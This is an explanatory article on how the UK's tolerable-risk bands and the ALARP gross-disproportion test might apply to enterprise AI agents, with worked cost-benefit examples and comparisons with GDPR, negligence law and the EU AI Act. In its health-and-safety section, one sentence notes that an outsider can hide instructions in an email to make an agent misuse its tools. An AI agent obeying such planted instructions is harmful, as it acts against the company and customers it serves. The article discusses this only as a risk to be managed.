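# Tolerable risk and the ALARP test for enterprise AI agents

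## What are the bands of tolerable risk, and what does ALARP ask?

An enterprise AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and takes actions in a company's software with some independence. It might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, decide that a refund is due and pay it, without anyone checking the steps. Suppose a company has tested such an agent on past cases and found that it works most of the time. The company must now decide whether to let it act on real accounts, and with which mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a cap on refund size. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. It will not be zero, so the company must decide how much to accept and how much to spend on lowering it.

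Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has a tolerability-of-risk framework for dangerous industries that sorts risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. There is also a duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that whoever controls a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

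HSE built the framework for injury, ill health and death. An agent that pays refunds mostly threatens money, private data and the company's reputation, so applying the bands to it extends them beyond their original purpose. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest statement of the framework, explains in its preface that it describes how HSE itself makes decisions, and that companies are welcome to adopt the approach if they allow for the difference in context.

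### How the framework came about

The framework grew out of the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear stations that workers and the public could tolerate. He held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. This attitude was new. Many experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and some said openly that discussing them in public only stirred up objections, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE had published the first version of that document in February 1988, and revised it after public comment and close examination at a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

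The nuclear document defined the terms HSE uses. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while still looking for ways to reduce it. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". A company that tolerates its agent's errors in this sense must therefore keep monitoring them and working to reduce them.

In 1999 HSE published a discussion document that extended the scheme beyond nuclear power to everything HSE regulates. HSE received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable, before publishing the 2001 document.

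HSE distinguishes a hazard, which is a thing's potential to cause harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. It prefers to treat the storage of a flammable liquid as the hazard, rather than the liquid's chemistry, because that leads directly to practical controls such as storing less, storing something safer, or storing it better. By the same reasoning, a company would do better to name an agent's access to customer accounts as the hazard than the underlying language model, which it usually cannot alter.

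### What each band requires

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk rises from bottom to top. An activity sits higher when it poses more risk to each individual or raises more of what HSE calls societal concerns, meaning the wider public reaction to a hazard that, for instance, could kill many people at once or falls unfairly on children.

The top band is the intolerable one, which HSE labels "unacceptable". HSE rules out any activity in this band, whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder (the person or company that must control the risk) can change the activity enough to bring its risk below the band, or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. For example, emergency crews may enter the band for a short time to save lives. HSE describes two ways an activity can end up there permanently. The risk may be so high and so hard to control that nobody could feel confident in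 any control measure. This was true of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns readily from solid to vapour, which Britain banned in regulations of 1967. Alternatively, the controls may satisfy experts but not society, as with the ban on employing under-18s in certain kinds of lead work.

HSE does not base either ban on a calculated probability. By the same reasoning, an agent that could do serious damage would belong in the top band if its owner had no control they trusted, even if the agent had done well in testing.

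The tolerable band covers risks that people bear for benefits such as employment, cheaper goods, convenience or electricity. HSE treats these risks as tolerable only if the duty holder assesses them properly, using the best available scientific evidence or, where that is lacking, the best available advice, and uses the assessment to choose controls. The residual risk must not be unduly high and must be ALARP. The duty holder must also review this judgement periodically, since new knowledge or techniques may have made further reductions possible.

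Risks in the broadly acceptable band are similar in size to those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE regards them as insignificant and adequately controlled, and does not usually ask for further action. For risks in the tolerable band, HSE wants controls to reduce the residual risk to near the bottom of the band or below it.

### Three ways of deciding what is safe enough

The bands are based on three criteria that regulators have used, alone or in combination, to decide how much protection is enough. HSE calls them "pure" criteria and considers each inadequate on its own.

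An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so it sets a maximum level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. It tends to push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, which cause needless alarm or expense. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure with its cost, both in money. The regulator can favour safety by requiring a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But a pure cost-benefit comparison sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out moral objections to certain hazards. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE remarks that, taken literally, this would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories.

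In HSE's framework, equity governs the top band and utility predominates in the middle and bottom bands, while technology-based standards complement them in all three. A company can therefore weigh cost against risk in the middle and bottom bands, but not in the top band. If the agent exposed some customers to an intolerable risk, the money saved on everyone else's refunds could not justify it.

### The numbers

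HSE has quantified the boundaries only for risk of death, and it calls the figures indicative. The lower boundary, between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk, is 1 in 1 million per person per year for both workers and the public. The upper boundary, between tolerable and intolerable risk, is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

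HSE justifies the figures by comparing them with other risks. It says people live with a background risk of death of about one in a hundred per year, averaged over a lifetime, and an extra risk of one in a million per year increases that by one ten-thousandth. The workers' ceiling is the level that HSE gave in the nuclear document for high-risk groups in relatively risky industries such as mining. Someone who worked at that level of risk for forty years would have roughly a one in 25 chance of being killed by the job. The ceiling for the public is ten times stricter, which fits HSE's observation that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose.

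The 2001 document also allows a comparison between these limits and the death rates of the time.

| Risk of death per person per year | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of the tolerable band, workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of the tolerable band, public |
| 1 in 12,984 | Workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (except sea fishing), 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 14,564 | Workers in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, 1999/2000 |
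| 1 in 21,438 | Workers in construction, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 388,565 | Workers in services, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Lower limit of the tolerable band, workers and public |
| 1 in 1,510,000 | Public, from the use of gas, yearly average 1994/95 to 1998/99 |

All four industry averages, including the service sector's, fall inside the tolerable band, although an average can hide a small group in much greater danger. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite" and gives two reasons. Hazards that put individuals at such risk nearly always raise societal concerns too, and these often play a far greater part in the decision. HSE also derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. So for most activities, the duty to keep reducing risk matters more than the upper limits.

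A regulator may still act on a risk that falls below the lower boundary. The risk from gas is below it, yet HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, in danger.

HSE asks readers to treat its figures as guidelines, interpret them with common sense and adapt them where societal concerns call for it, as it has done itself. For accidents at major industrial sites, it proposed that a risk of killing 50 or more people in one event is intolerable if the frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. That figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements, so it reflects a political decision about a particular place. For most new housing near chemical plants, HSE is stricter than its general ceiling for the public. It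 advises against significant developments where the individual risk of death is above ten in a million per year, because refusing houses that have not been built costs relatively little. A company considering an agent before launch is in a somewhat similar position, since rejecting the agent costs more once staff and customers rely on it.

HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. Otherwise an employer could make a dangerous job look safe by regularly replacing workers so that no one was exposed for long. For an agent, the equivalent would be the customer with the most to lose from its mistakes, and an average over all customers would miss that person's risk.

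### ALARP applies in every band

ALARP applies in the broadly acceptable band as well as the middle band, where HSE names it as a condition of tolerating a risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires risk reduction "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes ALARP as the nuclear industry's day-to-day term for this, and HSE applies the same tests to both phrases. The regulator presses less hard in the broadly acceptable band, but HSE writes that duty holders there must still reduce risks wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so. For example, suppose an agent only drafts summaries of internal meetings and poses a trivial risk. If a free setting would stop it from sending mail outside the company, ALARP requires the company to switch that setting on.

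The duty to reduce risk also applies in the intolerable band, but a company that has taken every reasonably practicable measure and is still above the ceiling has to stop the activity.

In practice, ALARP rarely begins with a calculation. HSE first expects a duty holder to at least match relevant good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. Duty holders weigh options explicitly where good practice is missing or inadequate. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* explains that HSE wrote its detailed ALARP guidance for its own staff to use in two situations, when work is so unusual that no good practice exists yet and when work could end in disaster. AI agents are new enough to fit the first description, at least for now.

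### Where the framework stands

HSE said on a web page last updated on 30 June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003. It was also moving the tolerability-of-risk framework onto web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

Since then the pressure has come from the nuclear industry. A government taskforce argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government agreed in March 2026 to do this for the nuclear sector. It objects to how the sector applies the framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites is 0.02 millisieverts, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government believes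 this target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

The government promised an expert panel, which was to report by June 2026. The panel was asked, among other things, whether to direct ONR to deem risks at or below the broadly acceptable level ALARP unless there are compelling reasons to the contrary. For nuclear sites, this would largely remove the ALARP duty in the lowest band. The government's complaint only partly supports such a direction. It is an argument against costly upgrades at very low risk, which ALARP's cost test should already rule out, but not against cheap ones.

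The UK government explicitly excluded HSE's framework and its numerical boundaries from the panel's remit because other sectors rely on them. At the end of September 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged the promised clarifications of nuclear risk definitions to be more than 90 days late.

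The bands and figures of 2001 therefore still apply to everyone outside the nuclear industry. The cost test is less settled, because the UK government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. It presented the change as help for nuclear employers, but courts use the test to interpret "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, which covers employers in general.

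## How does the gross-disproportion test weigh cost against risk?

The words "grossly disproportionate" go back to Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of such roads unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board, which ran Britain's nationalised pits, argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much, but the Court of Appeal found against it.

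In Lord Justice Asquith's description of the test, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, meaning the money, time or trouble that the necessary measures would take. The owner may leave the measures out only by showing "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof is therefore on the owner, and an injured worker does not have to prove that the measure was worth the sacrifice.

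Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE takes this as a reason to require a larger disproportion at higher risks, though it concedes that no authoritative case law settles the question. But Tucker's remark is also consistent with a fixed ratio of cost to benefit, because a greater risk already weighs more in Asquith's comparison and so justifies more spending. HSE's reading raises the ratio as well, so it counts the greater danger twice.

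### The test as a formula

To turn the scales into arithmetic, the duty holder expresses both sides in money. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a duty holder may refuse a measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The cost of a measure is the sacrifice it requires minus any savings it brings. Its benefit is the value of the harm it prevents. For each kind of harm, the duty holder multiplies together the number of people an accident would hurt, the value of sparing one person that harm, the reduction in the yearly chance of the accident, and the number of years the measure will last.

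Suppose a machine guard would prevent £10,000 worth of injuries over its life and the disproportion factor is 3. The company must fit the guard if it costs up to £30,000. Under a plain comparison of cost and benefit, the limit would be £10,000.

### What counts as a cost

HSE examines claimed costs closely, since a company that wants to avoid a measure has a reason to inflate them. Installation, operation, training and extra maintenance count as costs, and so does lost productivity, such as when a new guard slows a machine. For an AI agent, lost productivity could be the largest cost, because checking every refund would delay each one.

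If a company must shut its plant solely to fit a safety measure, the lost business also counts as a cost, but HSE expects the company to do the work during planned maintenance where it can. Postponed output does not count as lost. An oil platform that stops for safety work can still produce the oil later, so its owner may count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs.

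HSE doesn't count spending beyond what the measure needs, such as the extra cost of a deluxe version. It also excludes costs that fall on anyone other than the company responsible for the risk. If a human check delayed customers' refunds by a day, the company could count its reviewers' wages but not the customers' inconvenience.

HSE wants firms to compete on equal terms, so it applies the same test whatever a firm's ability to pay and does not accept a project's thin margins as a defence. ONR, the nuclear regulator, takes the same position in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, but allows that difficulties in prioritising work can sometimes count as time or trouble.

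If a measure also cuts running costs or prevents damage to the plant, the duty holder subtracts that money from the cost rather than adding it to the benefit. This matters because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits. For example, a measure might cost £100,000, prevent £8,000 worth of injuries and save £10,000 in repairs, with a factor of 10. If the repairs count as a saving, the ratio of cost to benefit is £90,000 to £8,000, or 11.25, and the duty holder may refuse the measure. If they count as a benefit, the ratio is £100,000 to £18,000, or about 5.6, and the duty holder must adopt it. HSE counts repairs as a benefit only where the plant itself serves safety, as a plant that treats hazardous waste does.

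HSE does not require companies to count the damage an accident would do to their reputation, share price or customer base, though it notes that the prospect of such damage often strongly influences decisions to invest in safer technology.

### What counts as a benefit

The benefit side includes every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community. It covers deaths, injuries, ill health, and environmental damage where the relevant law deals with it. If a measure aimed at one type of accident also prevents other harms, those count too. The 1974 Act concerns health, safety and welfare, so a customer's financial loss is not part of the legal calculation.

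Some measures move risk from one person to another, and HSE's treatment of them depends on whether the hazard stays the same. If an extractor fan protects workers by blowing fumes at the neighbours, the hazard is the same, so the duty holder subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the benefit. A protective platform on a scaffold shields passers-by from falling objects but exposes the scaffolders who build it to falls from a height. Falling is a different hazard, so the duty holder must reduce it to ALARP separately. If the scaffolders' risk would still exceed the risk to passers-by when both are properly controlled, the company should not build the platform. A company that adds human review to an agent would face a small version of this problem if its reviewers could then read customers' private records.

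HSE wants duty holders to assess risk across their whole system and then at each location. A measure that costs too much to apply everywhere may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is highest or the work is cheapest. The Coal Board had argued from the cost of securing every road in every pit, but under HSE's approach it would also have had to consider the most dangerous roads separately.

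### Choosing the disproportion factor

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The figures people still quote come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. HSE reports that its nuclear division took these figures as a starting point and that its division for hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

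HSE has no algorithm for picking a factor. The duty holder has to argue for one based on the circumstances, and may look at what others have applied to the same kind of hazard or in the same industry. HSE also thinks the factor should reflect the number of people one event could kill, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

Industries have filled the gap with conventions. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10, unless a member company already has its own figure. It treats 1 as the minimum, since a lower factor would let a company refuse a measure that cost less than the harm it prevented. Owners of AI agents have little precedent of this kind.

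### HSE's chemical plant

HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant that has 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340 more, and analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

| Harm from one explosion | People | Value per person (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
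| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The total looks small beside 20 deaths because the chance of an explosion in 25 years is only 1 in 4,000. One explosion would cause about £37 million of harm at these values, and £37 million divided by 4,000 is roughly £9,300. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here. Multiplying by 10 gives a ceiling of about £93,000, and a company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

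HSE offers this as a coarse way to screen measures, without discounting or inflation, and its values are more than twenty years old. UKOPA gives a more recent value for preventing one death, about £2.5 million in 2025 prices, which it reached by raising HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million in line with retail prices. The £2.5 million may be low, because HSE's own figure had already grown to £1,336,800 by 2003, and UKOPA tells operators to treat the £2.5 million as a minimum. If the values for injuries rose in the same proportion as the value for a death, the benefit in the chemical-plant example would be about £17,400 today and the ceiling about £174,000.

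UKOPA runs the same test in a different order. It divides the yearly cost of a measure by the number of casualties the measure prevents each year, then compares the resulting cost per casualty prevented with the value of preventing a death. Counting only deaths, the chemical plant can expect 0.0002 deaths a year (20 deaths at 1 in 100,000). A measure that removed the risk for £3,000 a year would therefore cost £15 million per death prevented. That is six times the £2.5 million value of preventing a death, which is below a factor of 10, so the company would have to adopt the measure.

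### Choosing between measures

Often several measures pass the test, and HSE then requires the one, or the combination, that leaves the lowest residual risk. It will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the disproportion factor is 5, option A costs £5,000 and prevents £6,000 of harm, and option B costs £40,000 and prevents £9,000. HSE compares each option with the present situation, which gives B a ratio of about 4.4, so B passes and the company must choose it over A. If B were compared with A instead, it would cost £35,000 more and prevent only £3,000 more harm, a ratio of nearly 12, and it would fail.

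For something not yet built, HSE instead has the duty holder start with an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and test every other option against it. This is because nobody can separate the cost of safety from the cost of construction. If option A were good practice for a new plant, the company could refuse option B. A company planning a new AI agent is in a similar position, so its choice of starting controls could decide the outcome.

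### Uncertain figures

An analysis of a rare accident depends on guesses about how often it happens and how bad it would be. HSE therefore expects the duty holder to run a sensitivity analysis, varying the main assumptions to see whether the answer changes, particularly when arguing against a measure. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, HSE does not find the result compelling unless the duty holder has already used the extreme value. In the chemical-plant example, an explosion three times as frequent would raise the spending ceiling from £93,000 to about £280,000.

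Discounting also favours safety. Economists count future sums as worth less today because people prefer to have money sooner. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, reasoning that people value safety more as they grow richer. At those rates, £1,000 in 25 years counts as about £420 today if it is a cost and about £690 if it is the value of prevented injury.

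HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP case, and a duty holder cannot use one to escape a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk or defend plainly poor engineering. ONR calls the test primarily qualitative. It wants the duty holder to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. Calculations can support that explanation where they are useful.

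### Relevant good practice

Most companies never need to calculate whether a control's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce. For familiar hazards, inspectors compare what a company does with relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE accepts as normally reducing a given risk to ALARP. Those who established the practice already considered risk, cost and feasibility, so a company that adopts it need not weigh them again, although the legal duty remains. A company can use cost-benefit analysis to depart from good practice only if it demonstrates "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective.

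ONR explains that "good" in "relevant good practice" means good enough to bring the risk to ALARP, and that best practice goes beyond what the law requires. Relevant good practice is a matter of regulatory policy and has no legal basis of its own, though a court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would likely carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, then other written standards from government, standards bodies and industry, and last an industry's unwritten practices. HSE cautions that even a universal practice may fall short of good practice.

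Good practice also changes, since new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. HSE therefore expects duty holders to keep checking it. An old plant may still lawfully carry more risk than a new one, because adding a measure later costs more than designing it in, and the plant has fewer years left to benefit from it. For novel work such as AI agents, good practice is only a starting point for a fuller argument.

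### Taking a safeguard away

Safety engineers call it reverse ALARP when a company argues for removing an existing safeguard because the savings would far outweigh the added risk. HSE allows duty holders to relax controls when circumstances change, provided the remaining controls still keep the risk ALARP.

Deciding whether to remove a safeguard involves different arithmetic from deciding whether to install it, because the company has already paid for installation. For example, a safeguard might cost £200,000 to install and £5,000 a year to run, and prevent £4,000 of harm a year for ten years. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company could have refused to install it, because the total cost of £250,000 was 6.25 times the £40,000 of harm prevented. After installation, only the running costs count, and they are 1.25 times the harm prevented. The company must therefore keep the safeguard,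 even though removing it would save £5,000 a year and allow only £4,000 of harm.

A good record can also be misleading. If reviewers have caught an agent's bad refunds for a year, the company's low losses reflect the risk with review in place. To justify removing review, the company would need to estimate the risk without it.

Duty holders sometimes argue instead that a risk will not last long enough to justify a safeguard, since a shorter period means a smaller benefit. ONR does not generally accept a short duration alone as a justification. For an ageing plant, it may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile if the plant has an irrevocable closing date, typically within ten years. By that standard, calling an agent's launch a pilot would not excuse weak controls, especially if the company could extend the pilot at will.

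### Does the test lead to overspending?

Any factor above 1 requires a company to spend more on preventing harm than the harm is worth at the official values. An economist can fairly object that the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. HSE answers that the factor compensates for imprecise estimates, since errors matter more where the danger is greater. But HSE also asks for conservative inputs, so a company may allow for uncertainty twice. If a cautious analyst overstates the frequency of an accident threefold and then applies a factor of 10, the spending limit is 30 times the true benefit.

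Economists have raised this point with the nuclear regulator, ONR, before. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, which ONR commissioned, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) judged ONR an impressive safety regulator but listed its guidance on gross disproportion among the areas it could refine. They also explained that the law intervenes because a company's own losses from an accident may be far smaller than the value society would put on the harm. That is a reason to count the harm in full, which a disproportion factor of 1 already does, but it does not by itself justify a factor of 10.

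In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that ALARP had become a "ratchet" that pushes nuclear operators towards ever lower risks for negligible benefit. It reported that the industry applies a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper limit of the tolerable band and 1 at the broadly acceptable level. It also questioned whether the law requires gross disproportion at all. An early line of cases asked only whether precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the stricter phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, traces the remark to Quantum v Baker. Lawyers disagree about whether it binds other courts.

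Few of the Taskforce's examples depend on the disproportion factor. In one, the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Hitachi-GE design that British regulators assessed, added costly air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would reduce each person's risk of a fatal cancer by about one in 200 million per year under the standard model of radiation risk. At £2.5 million per death, this is worth just over a penny a year to each person who would have received the dose. A factor of 10 raises it to about 12 pence. Unless a very large number of people would have received that dose, the existing test would have allowed the designers to refuse the filters.

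A second dispute over the same reactor concerned how high a crane may lift spent fuel. Some inspectors held the design to a 30-centimetre limit taken from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative they raised was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The Taskforce calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate, so by its account the test, properly applied, would have excluded them.

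The Taskforce also found that operators rarely put figures on the cost side and that most ALARP arguments are qualitative. It reported that operators often add controls because doing so looks easier than arguing with a regulator. One operator that did argue, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate treatment of earthquake protection at a new facility. This suggests that the overspending comes more from caution, and from treating good practice as compulsory, than from the size of the factor. An undefined word like "gross" may still add to that caution, since an operator cannot be sure when it has done enough.

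Defenders of the current approach reply that the numerical targets are not binding and only guide inspectors on when to stop pressing for improvement. The Taskforce answers that ONR describes them as reflecting modern standards and expectations, so people on both sides treat them as goals. ONR's October 2025 guide supports the defenders on paper, since it says inspectors should not normally consider best practice and will not usually seek further improvement once a risk is broadly acceptable.

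Regulators and industry also drafted joint principles, which the UK government published as *Ways of Working* (2025). *Ways of Working* distinguishes reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable from eliminating it at any cost. It advises requiring less evidence for risks that are hard to distinguish from those of everyday life, and warns against piling one conservative assumption on another. The principles add no new requirements, so they help only if inspectors and operators change how they behave.

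The Taskforce wanted to drop the word "gross" and ask whether a measure is proportionate, given the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, and the cost. Its test would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, which would bring wider benefits into a calculation that now counts only the duty holder's sacrifice. The UK government chose to define "grossly disproportionate" instead, and in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) it promised to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and to keep the present level of protection. A definition might help, since the government's own summary, read literally, reverses the test by asking whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

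Critics worry about who will now decide these questions. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers ask in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) how much the reforms may reduce regulatory independence. A panel under Lord Vallance oversees the programme and reports to the prime minister's office, among others. ONR's chief executive is a core member of the panel, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

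The size of the factor strongly affects how much a company must spend. In HSE's chemical plant example, a factor of 10 allows for spending about £93,000 to remove the risk. If Parliament or the courts reduced the test to a simple comparison of cost and benefit, the figure would be £9,283.

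## Does the law require ALARP for AI agents, and should it?

A company has to meet the gross-disproportion test only where a law imposes it. In Great Britain that law is mainly the 1974 Act, which requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff and the health and safety of anyone else their business affects. A customer who loses money, or whose private data leaks, has to rely on other laws.

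### Agents that fall under the 1974 Act

HSE regards the Act as applying to AI as it does to any other technology, because the Act sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must therefore assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE includes cyber security threats in this duty, which matters for agents because an outsider can make an agent misuse its tools by hiding instructions in an email it reads.

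Whether the Act applies depends on what the agent does. A warehouse company whose agent draws up the staff rota owes the full ALARP duty, because someone may get hurt if the agent gives forklift drivers too many night shifts in a row. So does a gas supplier whose agent sorts messages and could file a report of a leak among the billing complaints. An agent that pays refunds or drafts contracts mostly falls outside the Act, because its errors cost money rather than injure people. The Act may still cover side effects, such as customers abusing shop staff after the agent wrongly refuses them refunds.

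Local councils, rather than HSE, enforce the Act in most shops, offices and warehouses, but employers there owe the same duty.

HSE has not yet explained which controls it would accept for an agent. At the end of 2025 it said only that it would keep developing its approach. It now plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It hopes that, as benchmarks develop, employers will manage AI risk like any other. It is also studying how people in high-hazard industries perform when they hand part of their thinking to a machine, which could affect how much risk reduction a company may claim from human review. Until there is agreed good practice for agents, the warehouse company has to make its own case that its controls are enough.

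ALARP is voluntary for the refund agent. The company chooses its own risk bands and disproportion factor, and no inspector checks them.

### How other laws decide what is enough

An agent that reads customer accounts processes personal data, so the EU or UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". A company decides what is appropriate by considering "the state of the art, the costs of implementation", the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

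Cost counts under the GDPR, but Article 32 has no equivalent of the word "gross", so it does not require a company to spend several times what the harm would cost. The GDPR is closer to ALARP on the burden of proof. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that a breach does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the organisation responsible for the data must prove its security was adequate.

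Negligence, the part of the common law that lets injured people sue those who failed to take reasonable care, has no single formula. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, list four factors that common-law courts weigh: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and the effect of precautions on the usefulness of the activity. The American judge Learned Hand put the first three into algebra in United States v Carroll Towing (1947). A defendant is negligent if

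B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. HSE's test multiplies the right-hand side by the disproportion factor, so Hand's formula amounts to ALARP with a factor of 1. Courts seldom do the sum. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, they generally try to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction.

The fourth factor is another way negligence differs from ALARP. Lower speed limits would prevent deaths, but they would also make driving less useful to everyone, and a court may take that into account. Customers' inconvenience from slow refunds would therefore be relevant in negligence, although HSE's test leaves it out.

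English negligence law contains a hint of an upper limit on acceptable risk. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman on the road outside a ground. Players had hit the ball that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found the club not liable because the risk was so small. Lord Reid added that the difficulty of preventing the harm should not count, and that a club should not play on a ground at all if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

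English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so a customer who received too little from the refund agent would normally rely on the contract or on consumer law.

### The AI Act's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act (2024) sorts AI systems by use. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. It can apply to a British company if people in the EU use its system's output. The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness, or allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The warehouse rota agent could therefore be high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent is not on the list.

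Article 9 obliges the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, to manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the draft article as a backstop. The Act is written on the assumption that some risk will remain after a provider has met all its separate requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires the provider to look for that remaining risk and reduce it to an acceptable level.

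The final wording requires that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and then to add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the change took effect on 27 July.

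| Law | What it protects | Operative words | How cost counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act | Health, safety and welfare | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Excuses a measure only if grossly disproportionate |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Security of personal data | "appropriate to the risk" | One factor among several, with no stated weight |
| Negligence | Mainly people and property | Reasonable care | Weighed against likelihood and severity |
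| AI Act, Article 9 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | "judged to be acceptable"; "as far as technically feasible" | Not mentioned |

These differences can decide whether a company needs a particular control. Suppose the warehouse company could buy software that checks every rota for fatigue. The software costs £50,000 a year and prevents £20,000 worth of injuries, a ratio of 2.5. The 1974 Act requires the purchase if the disproportion factor is 3, the highest that Locke suggested for workers, but Hand's formula does not. Article 9, read literally, requires it if it is technically feasible, even if it cost £5 million.

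### Is Article 9 a form of ALARP?

On one reading, the EU AI Act follows the ALARP framework. Its prohibited practices form the intolerable band, and its high-risk systems form the tolerable band, where a provider must reduce the risk to ALARP. Systems with lighter duties or none form the bottom band.

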